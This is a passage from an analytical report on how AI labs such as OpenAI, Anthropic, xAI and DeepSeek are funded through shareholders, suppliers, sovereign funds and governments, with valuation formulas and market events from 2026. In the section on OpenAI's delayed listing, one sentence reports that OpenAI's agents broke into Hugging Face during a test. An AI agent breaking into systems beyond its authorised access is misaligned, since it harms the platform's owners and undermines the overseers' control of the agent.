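The money suppliers have promised also wouldn't fund a growing research programme for long. If Anthropic spent all $77 billion of the undrawn notes on research and used no customer revenue, the money would last about 1.6 years with its budget growing 1.8 times a year from $20 billion, or 1.2 years with growth of 2.5 times. Suppliers could promise more, but chip makers earn much of their profit from hyperscalers that are already borrowing to buy the chips. If slow adoption made those companies cut their orders, chip makers would have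 less profit to put into labs.

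## Why do shareholders fund AI labs that lose money, and when would they stop?

A lab that can't get enough money from customers, lenders or suppliers can sell shares. The company never has to repay shareholders, who can lose their whole investment, but there is no fixed limit on what their shares could be worth. A fund that puts $10 million into each of ten start-ups can lose all of it on nine and still make a profit if its stake in the tenth becomes worth more than $100 million. Investors can treat an AI lab the same way, except that the sums are far larger and there are only a few labs to choose from.

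### How large the payoff has to be

Suppose investors put $500 billion into a lab. They think it has a 10% chance of succeeding within ten years, and they expect to lose everything if it fails. They want an average return of 15% a year after allowing for the chance of failure. At 15%, $500 billion grows to about $2 trillion in ten years. Because the investors collect only one time in ten, success has to pay ten times as much, or about $20 trillion. In general, the payoff they need is

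$$V = \frac{I\,(1+r)^n}{p}$$

where $I$ is the investment, $r$ the required yearly return, $n$ the number of years and $p$ the chance of success.

| Chance of success | Payoff needed | Yearly profit needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | $4.0tn | $160bn |
| 25% | $8.1tn | $320bn |
| 10% | $20.2tn | $810bn |
| 5% | $40.5tn | $1.6tn |
| 1% | $202tn | $8.1tn |

(The last column assumes that the stock market values a successful lab at 25 times its yearly profit.)

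If the chance of success is 10%, the lab's eventual profit has to be about $810 billion, more than the roughly $750 billion of operating cash flow that the five largest technology companies combined should generate in 2026. That would seem absurd for an ordinary company, but someone who thinks AI may soon do most remote-capable work could find the bet reasonable. Erdil put the wages for all such work at roughly $20 trillion a year worldwide, and $810 billion is about 4% of that. If the chance is 1%, the required payoff is larger than a year of world output, and it is hard to see how any company could deliver it.

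The payoff in the table is the value of the investors' own stake. If founders, staff and later investors end up with half of the shares, the whole lab has to be worth about $40 trillion in the 10% case. If a failed lab still returned $250 billion after ten years, the payoff needed from success in the same case would fall only from $20.2 trillion to $18 trillion.

Nobody can check the 10% figure, because there is no set of past labs to calculate a success rate from. One investor can believe 5% and another 10%, and no data will settle the disagreement for years. Some buyers may not have a figure in mind and just expect to sell their shares to somebody more optimistic.

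### Changes of belief

The same formula, turned round, gives what a stake is worth today:

$$\text{value today} = \frac{p\,V}{(1+r)^n}$$

Suppose a stake would pay $20.2 trillion if the lab succeeded, and the investors' beliefs change while the lab stays the same.

| What investors believe | Value today |
|---|---|
| 10% chance, ten years, 15% required return | $500bn |
| The chance is only 5% | $250bn |
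| Success will take 15 years | $249bn |
| The required return is 20%, because other investments pay more | $327bn |
| All three changes at once | $66bn |

A five-year delay reduces a lab's value as much as halving its chance of success, so slow adoption can hurt its share price even if investors remain sure that AI will eventually transform the economy. Discussing Anthropic in WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), Morningstar analyst Malik Ahmed Khan said he doesn't know whether business adoption of AI will resemble that of radios, which went from about 10% to 90% of American homes within a decade, or that of washing machines, which took several decades.

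Present revenue isn't in the formula, but a lab whose sales are growing quickly looks more likely to succeed, and to do so sooner. Most of OpenAI's price depends on future revenue. It expects about $35 billion of revenue in 2026, so investors who value it at $1.25 trillion are paying about 36 times its yearly sales. To earn 15% a year, before allowing for new shares or the chance of failure, they need it to be worth about $2.2 trillion by the end of 2030, which is only about six times the $350 billion of revenue that OpenAI forecasts for that year.

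Safe Superintelligence raised its first billions without any revenue. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded the company in June 2024 and said it would release nothing before it had built a safe superintelligence. It raised $1 billion that September at a reported valuation of $5 billion, and another $2 billion in April 2025 at a reported $32 billion. Thinking Machines Lab, founded by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, raised about $2 billion in mid-2025, also before it had a product.

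These cases show that labs can raise money for frontier AI research without adoption, but only on a modest scale. Safe Superintelligence's $3 billion would have paid for less than a month of Anthropic's compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. Investors can write off a few billion dollars bet on a famous researcher more easily than the tens of billions a year that OpenAI has been seeking.

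### OpenAI's cash needs

In July 2026 OpenAI prepared a presentation for investors, which the Financial Times obtained. According to CNA's summary, *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, OpenAI expected $840 billion of revenue from 2026 to 2030 and $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports another $262 billion of other spending. This leaves a shortfall of $278 billion, down from the $305 billion that OpenAI had projected in May.

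By December, OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026, about 80% more than it had planned, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI expects to burn $45bn in cash this year, The Information reports* (2026). The forecast for 2027 is based on revenue tripling to about $105 billion. If revenue only doubled and costs stayed the same, OpenAI would need another $35 billion that year.

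OpenAI raised its largest round in March, before these doubts arose, taking in $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion. That would cover its expected cash burn for 2026 and 2027 with $37 billion left over, and the July forecast projected that the money would run out by 2028.

In September OpenAI set out to raise at least $30 billion more at a valuation of $1.4 trillion. It cut the target to between $15 billion and $20 billion at $1.25 trillion as AI shares fell. By November 6 it had raised about $11 billion from investment firms including Coatue and T. Rowe Price, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI completes $11 billion portion of funding at $1.25 trillion value*. Interfax-Ukraine's *OpenAI провела інвестраунд на $15 млрд, отримавши оцінку в $1,25 трлн* reported that the total had reached $15 billion within a week. In early December OpenAI was still seeking the rest and had given investors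 more time.

The full $20 billion would cover about five months of OpenAI's spending at its 2026 rate. Added to the March funding, it makes $142 billion, about half of the $278 billion shortfall. Anyone buying shares now therefore has to believe that OpenAI will succeed and that others will provide roughly $136 billion later. If investors begin to doubt each other, the lab can run out of money even though each would have funded it if the others had too. Bank runs are similar but faster, because depositors can withdraw their money, while shareholders can only decline to add more.

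Investors had several complaints about OpenAI. Its operating loss, including staff pay in shares, was about $13.5 billion in the third quarter, compared with Anthropic's $567 million. TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation* mentions doubts about OpenAI's non-binding spending commitments and annualised revenue figures. *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI told investors in September that its annualised revenue was $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them a month earlier. An adviser to wealthy investors told the Financial Times that none of their clients was interested.

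OpenAI's revenue was still growing quickly when this happened. It rose by about half in one quarter, to $10 billion, but the adjusted operating loss, which excludes pay in shares, also grew, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. Shareholders may therefore hold back well before growth stops if they think costs are growing with revenue. The new investors did accept a valuation 47% above March's, so they were willing to pay more per share than before, but there were far fewer of them. OpenAI would have had to offer a lower price to find out how much more it could raise.

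A stock-market listing would give OpenAI access to many more investors. It filed confidentially for one in June, but in September its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that it wouldn't list in 2026 because of concerns about AI safety. Two months earlier, OpenAI's agents had broken into the software platform Hugging Face during a test. According to Tom's Hardware, outside experts attribute the delay to OpenAI's worries about how public investors would value its losses, and the two explanations could both be true. The listing is now due in the first half of 2027, and two OpenAI investors think the company may have to accept a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless sentiment improves.

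### Owners who want more than a return

Most of the money OpenAI raised in March came from investors with interests beyond its share price. Amazon committed $50 billion and SoftBank, a Japanese technology investment group, $30 billion, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI secures $11 billion in fresh funding at $1.25 trillion valuation* (2026). Together with Nvidia's $30 billion, these commitments made up 90% of the round.

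A financial investor such as Coatue or T. Rowe Price wants to sell its shares for more than it paid. Amazon and Nvidia also want OpenAI as a customer. Suppose a cloud company pays $10 billion for shares in a lab that it thinks are worth only $7 billion. The investment is still worth making if the company also expects $4 billion of profit from selling computing to the lab. A lab can therefore raise money from these strategic investors on terms that a financial investor would refuse. But both the value of the shares and the $4 billion of profit depend on the lab's growth.

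SoftBank is harder to classify because it invests for profit, but its founder, Masayoshi Son, has also talked about artificial superintelligence for years and has repeatedly made very large bets on it. Owners with such convictions may keep paying after others have stopped, but they can spend only what they own or can borrow, and $30 billion would cover less than a year of OpenAI's cash burn.

Strong convictions can also lead an owner to spend less. On the day Anthropic listed, Dario Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe, and not to bend to business pressure. A lab keeping such a promise could slow its training even though its shareholders were ready to fund more.

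Elon Musk's xAI reached public shareholders before it had shown that it could support itself. In early 2026 it raised $20 billion from private investors and then merged with SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. SpaceX listed in June at $135 a share, raising $75 billion at first and $85.7 billion in total after the banks running the sale used their option to buy extra shares.

The merger gives the lab behind Grok some of the advantages that DeepMind has inside Alphabet. People who buy SpaceX shares for its rockets or its satellite internet service also fund AI research, even if they would not have bought shares in xAI. SpaceX also needs money for rockets and satellites, so $85.7 billion is an upper limit on what the listing contributed to AI. SpaceX's share price rose above $200, fell to about $108 and was back near $135 by mid-November.

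### The fall in AI shares

The Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, fell by more than 11% between early October and November 19, 2026. On November 25, the Nasdaq-100, which covers the index's 100 largest companies outside finance, closed about 17% below its October record after briefly being down about 20%, according to The Business Times' *Nasdaq-100 slides into correction as AI doubts and inflation collide*.

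One of the worst days was November 5, after the Democrats won the American midterm elections. The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) reported that investors feared the new Congress would restrict data-centre construction. During the day, Nvidia fell 9%, AMD 15% and CoreWeave 12%. Applied Digital, Cipher Digital and IREN, smaller companies that provide data centres or rent out computing, each fell more than 14%. Analysts at UBS estimated that pauses in construction could threaten about 30% of the data-centre capacity the United States was expected to add in 2028.

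Doubts about AI spending were only one cause of the autumn decline. Inflation reached 3.8%, the White House announced new tariffs, and investors began to expect higher interest rates. Higher rates reduce the value of any company whose profits are far in the future. In the earlier example, raising the required return from 15% to 16% lowers the value of the stake by 8%, even if expectations about AI stay the same.

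### Anthropic sells shares in a falling market

Anthropic went ahead with its listing in the middle of this. On November 18 it priced its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78. The company sold 956 million shares for about $79 billion. Its seven founders sold another 23 million, so about $1.9 billion of the $81.3 billion total went to them and isn't available for research. WGCU puts the total at more than $107 billion by including the suppliers' $26 billion private placement. The banks could also buy up to 147 million extra shares, which would raise another $12.2 billion for Anthropic.

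Anthropic set the price range after the market fell, so selling above it is less impressive than it sounds. The final price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, which implies a range of roughly $1.3 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Some investors had talked of $2 trillion in October, but by early November potential buyers were discussing $1.2 trillion to $1.3 trillion. The sale shows that demand had recovered from that low, though buyers still paid a quarter less than the $2 trillion discussed in October.

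Anthropic's shares closed 17% above the offer price on their first day of trading, while the main American indexes fell to seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*).

Some investors were treating AI labs differently from the companies that build for them. Brad Gerstner, who runs the investment firm Altimeter Capital, said the firm had cut its holdings in chips and data centres but had asked for $5 billion of Anthropic shares, the largest request in its 20-year history. Gavin Ezekowitz of BFA Global Investors told Moran that the market might be moving on from "investment in compute at any cost" to judging what the compute achieves. Both men had reason to praise the sale, since Altimeter was an early investor in Anthropic and Ezekowitz says he expects the company to do well.

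OpenAI's difficulties suggest that revenue alone wasn't enough. It had $10 billion of quarterly sales and still struggled to raise $20 billion in the same weeks. One investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic told the Financial Times that their valuations shouldn't be within 20% of each other. They were 17% apart, at $1.25 trillion and $1.5 trillion. The third-quarter accounts support the investor's view, since OpenAI lost about $1.35 for each dollar of revenue and Anthropic lost about three cents. In November, investors seem to have distinguished between companies that can nearly pay their own way and companies that still need a great deal of other people's money, a group that includes both OpenAI and CoreWeave.

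The election may also explain part of the gap. A pause in construction would directly reduce the sales of chip makers and data-centre companies. A lab that already has computing under contract might suffer less at first, or even charge more. If that is why infrastructure shares fell further, the gap is weak evidence about confidence in AI revenue. The two groups' share prices also cannot diverge for long, since each group depends on the other.

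Public investors also changed their minds about Anthropic within days. The shares reached $115.10 on November 19, then fell 36% to $73.85 on November 25, below the offer price. By December 3 they had risen 65% from that low to a record $122.18, according to CNA's *Anthropic hits record high as post-IPO slump fades*. Anthropic's business can't have changed that much in two weeks. If it had tried to sell its shares on November 25 instead of November 18, it would probably have raised less, or waited.

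### If revenue stalled

The November sale tested whether shareholders would fund a fast-growing lab in a bad market. Anthropic's revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. The sale therefore doesn't show how shareholders would respond to a lab whose revenue had stopped growing, and no large AI lab has yet tried to sell shares in that position.

Anthropic raised $79 billion by selling about 5% of itself at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, or about 28 times its likely revenue for 2026. If revenue stalled at $54 billion a year and investors valued the company at only five times that, or $270 billion, raising the same amount would require selling about 29% of it. Existing shareholders might agree to that once to save the business, but a lab with a growing budget would need to raise an even larger sum the following year.

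Even then, shareholders couldn't take back what they had already paid. Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June, and its share of the November sale brings that to about $211 billion, leaving out cash flows in between. If revenue covered all its other costs, including its compute commitments for serving customers, this reserve could fund a research budget starting from $20 billion a year for 2.9 years if the budget grew 1.8 times a year, or for 2.1 years if it grew 2.5 times a year. OpenAI has less time. Its July forecast already relied on new money by 2028, and it has since raised its estimate of its 2026 cash burn.

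## Could governments and sovereign wealth funds pay instead?

A government doesn't need a profit, so in principle it could keep paying for AI research after customers and shareholders had given up. Public money can reach a lab in four ways, and they don't all help it equally:

- A sovereign wealth fund can buy shares. $1 billion of new shares gives the lab $1 billion for research, but the fund usually wants a return, as other shareholders do.
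- A government can spend directly, through research grants or subsidised computing, and ask for nothing back except results.
- Government agencies can buy AI services. At Anthropic's margins in the first half of 2026, $1 billion of sales would leave about $660 million for research after the costs of serving and selling.
- A government can guarantee a lab's debts or lend to it cheaply. The lab gets more money now, but it has to repay it.

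### The Gulf's stakes in AI labs

MGX, an investment firm in Abu Dhabi, owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The sovereign fund Mubadala and the AI company G42 launched it in 2024, and the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates chairs it, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). Between January and May 2026, MGX took part in four funding rounds that raised $237 billion for these labs. Most of that must have come from other investors, because MGX plans to spend only about $10 billion a year, according to NDTV's *OpenAI, Anthropic Backer Raises $49 Billion AI Fund*. MGX's $49 billion fund includes money from institutions and private investors in Asia and Europe, so not all of it is public money.

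*Abu Dhabi's MGX emerges as major winner in Anthropic IPO* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that MGX had a paper gain of about $20 billion after Anthropic's listing, but Anthropic can't spend that gain. The size of a large data-centre deal can also overstate how much new money goes into AI. MGX belongs to a group that agreed in October 2025 to buy Aligned Data Centers for an estimated $40 billion, according to The National's *Abu Dhabi's MGX touts participation in Anthropic's $65bn Series H funding* (2026). The purchase price goes to Aligned's previous owners, who don't have to spend it on AI.

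The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) joined three Anthropic rounds between September 2025 and May 2026. It did not disclose how much it put into the first, according to Maceda's *Qatar backs US firm Anthropic's $13bln fundraise*. For a rough comparison, Singapore's state fund GIC put more than $4.5 billion into Anthropic over three rounds, according to Chong's *‘IPO and beyond’*. That is about 3% of everything Anthropic had raised by June.

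Qatar's larger figures are for planned investments. QIA intends to invest $500 billion in the United States over ten years, but that covers every industry. According to *Saudi Aramco Buys $2.6B Stake in HUMAIN* (Blake, 2026), Qatar's national AI company, Qai, and the investment firm Brookfield have announced a $20 billion partnership to build AI infrastructure.

Saudi Arabia's sovereign fund launched an AI company, Humain, in May 2025. Humain paid $3 billion for xAI shares in January 2026. The state oil company Aramco has since taken 49% of Humain and is due to put in about $2.6 billion of cash during 2026 (Abdel Azim, 2026, *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection*), which is less than Humain spent on xAI.

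Humain also wants 3 gigawatts of data centres by 2030, and its financing shows how much smaller a signed contract can be than the deal first announced. In January 2026 it agreed non-binding terms with a Saudi infrastructure fund for up to $1.2 billion to finance up to 250 megawatts. In November the two signed loans of up to $667 million. Of that, $293 million is for chips, enough for about 25 megawatts, and the rest is for grid connections, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026). At the same cost per megawatt, chip loans for 3 gigawatts would come to about $35 billion, more than 13 times Aramco's cash.

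The Gulf states want a return on their shares, but they also hope AI will make their economies less dependent on oil, and for that they need American chips and labs. In November 2025 the US government reversed earlier restrictions and let Humain and G42 buy up to 35,000 advanced chips each. xAI plans a 500-megawatt data centre in Saudi Arabia, and OpenAI and Oracle are to operate one in Abu Dhabi, according to Observer's *Humain CEO Tareq Amin Injects $3B Into Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Anthropic at first ruled out Gulf money on moral and national security grounds, but later changed its mind.

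Oil income doesn't depend on how many firms adopt AI, so Gulf funds could still have money to invest when American shareholders were losing theirs. But oil income can fall too, and low prices have already made the Saudi government rethink some of its grandest construction projects, as TAG24 reported in *Elon Musk's xAI scores massive investment from Saudi Arabia's Humain*. Even a fund that spent everything on AI would run out fairly soon. Darasha's *Qatar’s QIA doubles down on Anthropic in $65bln funding round* puts QIA's assets at more than $580 billion. If QIA could sell all of them at full value, the proceeds would cover about nine months of the five largest technology companies' 2026 capex. Alternatively, they could fund one research programme like Anthropic's, starting from $20 billion a year, for 4.4 years if its budget grew by a factor of 1.8 each year, or 3.1 years if it grew by a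 factor of 2.5.

### DeepSeek and the Chinese state

DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese lab, began without state money or much revenue. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, paid for it with profits from High-Flyer, the quantitative hedge fund he ran. For years he refused outside capital. In 2026 he changed course to pay for more computing and better staff benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. One rich patron could fund a cheap frontier-style lab without adoption revenue, but not an expensive one.

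DeepSeek raised about $7.4 billion in its first outside round in June, including around $3 billion from Liang. China's national AI investment fund supplied only about $150 million, or 2%, though under earlier plans it might have led the round, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* reported that the state fund bought its shares directly and kept its voting rights, while the other outside investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, with no votes and no right to sell for five years. So the state may have more influence over DeepSeek than its small share of the funding suggests.

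A second round later in the year raised about $15 billion. The battery maker CATL and the internet company Tencent were among the largest investors, according to The Business Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* adds that some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions took part. Together, the two rounds raised less than a fifth of what OpenAI raised in March 2026.

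China's national AI fund started in early 2025 with about 60 billion yuan (roughly $9 billion) for the whole industry. City governments also have funds, and they tend to expect local benefits in return for investing. In March 2025, a Hangzhou state fund joined a funding round of more than 1 billion yuan ($137 million) for Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Zhipu said it would focus on serving businesses in Hangzhou's province and the wider Yangtze delta, according to HotNews.ro's *Unul dintre „tigrii AI” chinezești obține o finanțare uriașă*.

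Local governments also make computing cheaper. Several give AI companies vouchers that cover part of the bill at an approved data centre, then reimburse the data centre. Shanghai set aside 600 million yuan (about $85 million) for such vouchers in 2025. Some provinces have cut electricity bills by as much as half for data centres that use Chinese chips. Nobody publishes a total for these subsidies, so China's public spending on AI could be well above the visible sums. Much of the state's money goes to chip making, for which a national fund raised 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion) in 2024. Better Chinese chips would eventually help DeepSeek, but the fund doesn't pay for the company's training runs.

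### What the US government has paid for

The US government mostly supports the labs as a customer. Its defence contracts from 2025 could pay up to $800 million in total. Political disputes can also end this income. *US government could take a stake in OpenAI* (Thubron, 2026) reports that by June 2026 the Pentagon had blacklisted Anthropic, even while the NSA was using its models.

In August 2025 the US government converted $11.1 billion of subsidies into a stake of nearly 10% in Intel, a chip maker that doesn't train frontier models. Congress had already provided for the subsidies, so taxpayers gained shares while Intel received little extra money.

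Officials have also discussed taking shares in AI labs, but this would bring the labs no money. Under the version Thubron describes, companies would hand over shares voluntarily and the public would receive the returns. OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the government 5% (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*). That stake would be worth $62.5 billion at OpenAI's autumn valuation of $1.25 trillion, and OpenAI's other shareholders would own a smaller share of the company.

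Federal research programmes provide money without asking for a return, but their budgets are much smaller than the AI labs' and mainly support scientists outside those labs. Civilian agencies have been spending roughly $3 billion a year on AI research. In May 2024 a bipartisan group of senators called for at least $32 billion a year, but Congress hasn't approved anything close to that. The Genesis Mission, which President Trump ordered in November 2025, applies AI to science at the Energy Department's national laboratories and began with about $320 million.

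### The argument over guarantees

On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, suggested that the federal government could provide a "backstop" for AI infrastructure. DQIndia's *Does OpenAI thinks the government need to backstop the future?* (2025) quotes her explaining that a guarantee would lower the cost of borrowing and let a company borrow more against each dollar of shareholders' money.

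A federal guarantee lets a borrower fund much more of a project with debt, and at a much lower interest rate. Suppose a lab's partner wants to build a $10 billion data centre. Without a guarantee, lenders provide 70% of the cost at 13% interest, the yield investors demanded in November 2026 on bonds for a data centre leased to CoreWeave. With a guarantee, they provide 90% at 5.5%, slightly above the government's own borrowing rate.

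| | No guarantee | Federal guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Loan | $7bn | $9bn |
| First year's interest | $910m | $495m |
| Shareholders' money needed | $3bn | $1bn |

The $3 billion that would have supported one data centre now supports three, but the risk has moved to taxpayers. If the borrower defaults immediately and the data centre sells for only $4 billion, the government has to pay lenders the other $5 billion they are owed.

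Friar withdrew the suggestion within hours. The next day David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote that there would be "no federal bailout for AI", and that America had at least five frontier companies and others would replace one that failed (Dataconomy, *Altman rejects idea of federal bailout after CFO floats backstop proposal*, 2025). Sam Altman said that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centres. But the company had asked for other help. In March 2025 it recommended tax credits and loans for companies building AI infrastructure, and in October it asked the government to extend a chip makers' tax credit to more of the AI supply chain, according to the Office of Senator Warren (2026).

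Sacks's argument works well if one lab fails because a rival has beaten it, but less well if AI revenue disappoints everywhere, because all five companies would then need money at once. *Why OpenAI won't need a government bailout* (Albergotti, 2025) argued that technology has no equivalent of a bank that is too big to fail, but it was written before AI companies issued more than $500 billion of debt in 2026. A government worried about the lenders might now see this differently. The terms of a bailout could also be bad for the public. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) recounts that when the American railroads were built, the public took much of the risk and the owners kept the profits. A bailout would also mostly repay lenders for data centres that already exist, and wouldn't necessarily pay for a larger training run.

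Chip makers have since supplied some of the guarantees that the government declined to give, including Nvidia's promise of up to $105 billion for OpenAI's Ohio campus. The government does support borrowing for electricity. In February 2026 the Energy Department agreed to lend $26.5 billion to two power companies in the Southeast, and it has over $289 billion of lending authority in all, according to Power Magazine's *Southern Co. Lands Largest Loan in DOE History*. The department expects the loans to save the borrowers over $300 million a year in interest. Lending the whole $289 billion on similar terms would save about $3.3 billion a year, shared among all the power companies' customers. Cheap loans can also finance power plants that might not get built otherwise, but adding power this way is slow. SAN's *Can a $17.5B federal loan for 10 nuclear plants solve America’s power* describes a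 proposal to lend $17.5 billion for ten nuclear reactors, which calls only for construction to be under way by 2030.

### Public money beside private spending

The table compares these sums with the roughly $800 billion of capex at the five largest technology companies in 2026.

| Source | Amount | Status | Share of one year's capex |
|---|---|---|---|
| GIC's investment in Anthropic | over $4.5bn | paid, over three rounds | 0.6% |
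| Humain's investment in xAI | $3bn | paid | 0.4% |
| China's AI fund in DeepSeek | $0.15bn | paid | 0.02% |
| Aramco's cash for Humain | $2.6bn | due during 2026 | 0.3% |
| US stake in Intel | $11.1bn | converted subsidies | 1.4% |
| US defence contracts of 2025 | $0.8bn | ceiling | 0.1% |
| MGX | $10bn a year | planned | 1.3% |
| Qai and Brookfield | $20bn | announced | 2.5% |
| Loans to Southeast power companies | $26.5bn | available until 2033 | 3.3% |
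| QIA's plan for the United States | $50bn a year | announced, all industries | 6.3% |

The three investments marked as paid add up to less than four days of capex. The true total for state investors is higher, since MGX and QIA don't publish what they paid for each stake, but based on the table, states are almost certainly minor investors in AI so far.

Governments have funded large technology projects before. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme each cost about 0.4% of American national income in their most expensive years, which would be about $130 billion today. The five companies' capex equals about 2.5% of American national income, or six times that share, though not all of it is for AI or spent in the United States.

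Apollo also gives a rough idea of how fast a democracy can raise a research budget. Congress gave NASA just under $1 billion for 1961 and $5.1 billion for 1964, multiplying its budget by about 1.7 each year. That is nearly as fast as the slowest plausible growth of frontier research budgets. NASA's budget then levelled off, and Congress had cut it by the time astronauts landed on the Moon in 1969.

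### When officials lost patience

Governments have funded AI before and later cut the funding. In a 1973 review for Britain's Science Research Council, the mathematician James Lighthill found that programs which solved small puzzles failed on realistic problems because the number of possibilities to search grew too fast. The council then withdrew most of its support, and serious AI research continued at only a few British universities.

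DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had paid for much of the early work in the United States. From 1971 it funded a five-year programme to make computers understand speech, with a target vocabulary of 1,000 words. Harpy, a system from Carnegie Mellon University, broadly met the target by 1976, but it was slow and understood only sentences that followed a restricted grammar. DARPA declined to fund the planned follow-up.

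Government funding returned in the 1980s, partly from fear of Japan, which had begun a national project to build intelligent computers. DARPA responded in 1983 with the Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about $1 billion over a decade and promised a driverless military vehicle and an automated assistant for pilots. Much of the hope rested on expert systems, programs that applied rules collected from human specialists. In 1987 Jack Schwartz, the new head of DARPA's computing office, judged that these were clever programming without much general progress. He cut AI funding deeply, and the initiative moved towards faster computers. The private market for specialised AI machines collapsed in the same year, which left companies poorly placed to replace the lost public money.

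These cuts are only a partial guide to what would happen now. Officials in 1973 and 1987 thought the technology had stalled, but if adoption is slow now, governments could still have models that keep improving and that soldiers and scientists already use. AI companies also have tens of billions of dollars of revenue, which earlier researchers never had. Still, a programme that works can lose its funding if politicians stop thinking they need it. Harpy's developers lost theirs after roughly meeting their target, and NASA's budget fell while Apollo was succeeding.

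### One project, not the whole industry

Governments are unlikely to fund the whole industry at its present rate of growth. The expected $1.3 trillion of capex in 2027 would be about 4% of American national income, more than the country spends on defence. The United States spent a far larger share during the Second World War, so the limit is political. A government would have to give AI a priority close to that of a war, and maintain it as spending rose each year.

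One national project is much more affordable. An Apollo-sized budget of $130 billion a year could pay for about three years of growth in a research programme like Anthropic's if spending started at $20 billion and grew 1.8 times a year, or two years if it grew 2.5 times a year. If spending started at OpenAI's $50 billion compute bill for 2026, it would reach the limit in about 19 months at the slower rate and just over a year at the faster one. The project could then keep spending $130 billion a year, but its computing would grow only as fast as chips improved. China could afford a similar project, since 0.4% of its national income is about $80 billion a year, several times what DeepSeek has raised.

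Neither government has committed anything like that to a single lab, and for now public money only supplements private funding. A sharp fall in AI investment could make a national project cheaper, because bankrupt data-centre companies and their lenders would have chips to rent out and few other customers. If rents halved, $130 billion would pay for computing that had previously cost $260 billion.

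## How much would AI progress slow if money became scarce?

A lab with a fixed budget can still improve its models, because chips get cheaper and researchers find methods that need fewer of them. A shortage of money would slow progress less if something other than money was already the main constraint, and more if finding better methods is expensive.

### Is money the limit now?

The rent on Nvidia's H100, a chip launched in 2022, rose by about 30% between November 2025 and spring 2026 because customers couldn't get newer models, according to *Silicon ceiling*. If labs lacked money and chips were plentiful, owners would have had to cut rents to find customers. Amazon had also nearly sold out of one generation of its own AI chips and had taken reservations for much of a later one, due in 2027.

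Memory is one cause of the shortage. AI chips need a special kind of fast memory, and its three big producers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, had already sold most of their 2026 supply. One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes roughly 170,000 memory wafers and 55,000 processor wafers (the silicon discs that factories cut into chips), according to Upcurious' *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?*. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2025 and expects a "low double-digit" number in 2027, Epoch AI reports. If that means 12 gigawatts, OpenAI's expansion alone would need about 1.7 million memory wafers. More money can't raise production quickly, since one new memory factory isn't due to make its first wafers until the second half of 2028.

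The evidence on electricity is thinner. A Stanford course page lists it as the tightest limit, with energy capacity growing 15% a year and chip production 45%, but these figures come from teaching material. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in both 2024 and 2025, so a single lab can grow much faster than the total supply if it gets power that others would have used. Local opposition has also stopped some construction. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled in the first three months of 2026, and $85 billion worth cancelled over three years. The three-year total is only about a tenth of what the five largest technology companies spent on capex in 2026 alone.

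Construction delays have held back even companies with plenty of cash. Microsoft does not expect some of the outside computing capacity due in the third quarter until the first half of 2027, according to 聯合新聞網's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫*. Alphabet still plans to spend more than $300 billion in 2027. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet together had nearly $1.7 trillion of unfilled orders in October, according to The Korea Times' *Big Tech earnings to test AI boom amid market turmoil* (2026), although some of those orders come from labs that need outside capital to pay for them.

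Money had become a limit for weaker borrowers by the autumn. *The $10 Trillion AI Build Meets Its Bankers* (Parekh, 2026) puts worldwide AI debt issuance at $113 billion in June and $23 billion in September. In October, Bloomberg spoke to more than 30 bankers, fund managers and private-equity executives, all of whom said financing a data centre had become considerably harder within months, according to Infobae's *Bancos e inversores frenan los préstamos para centros de datos de IA* (2026). Bloomberg counted at least 18 data-centre financings with double-digit yields. The head of Ares Management, a large private lender, said his firm would stay out of chip loans because he couldn't judge how fast the chips lose value.

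Construction delays can also make money scarce. One hedge fund turned down a deal because the tenant could leave if the project ran more than three months late. Lenders worried more about such clauses after Oracle gave notice in September that it might postpone payments on a large New Mexico data centre if construction fell behind schedule. In late 2026, the strongest companies mostly lacked finished computing capacity, while smaller ones struggled to get affordable loans.

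When chips are scarce, a cut in spending first lowers their price. Suppose buyers pay $130 billion for chips that would have cost $100 billion before the shortage. They could spend 23% less and still get all of them if the chip makers accepted the old price, which their high margins would allow.

### What happens after a cut

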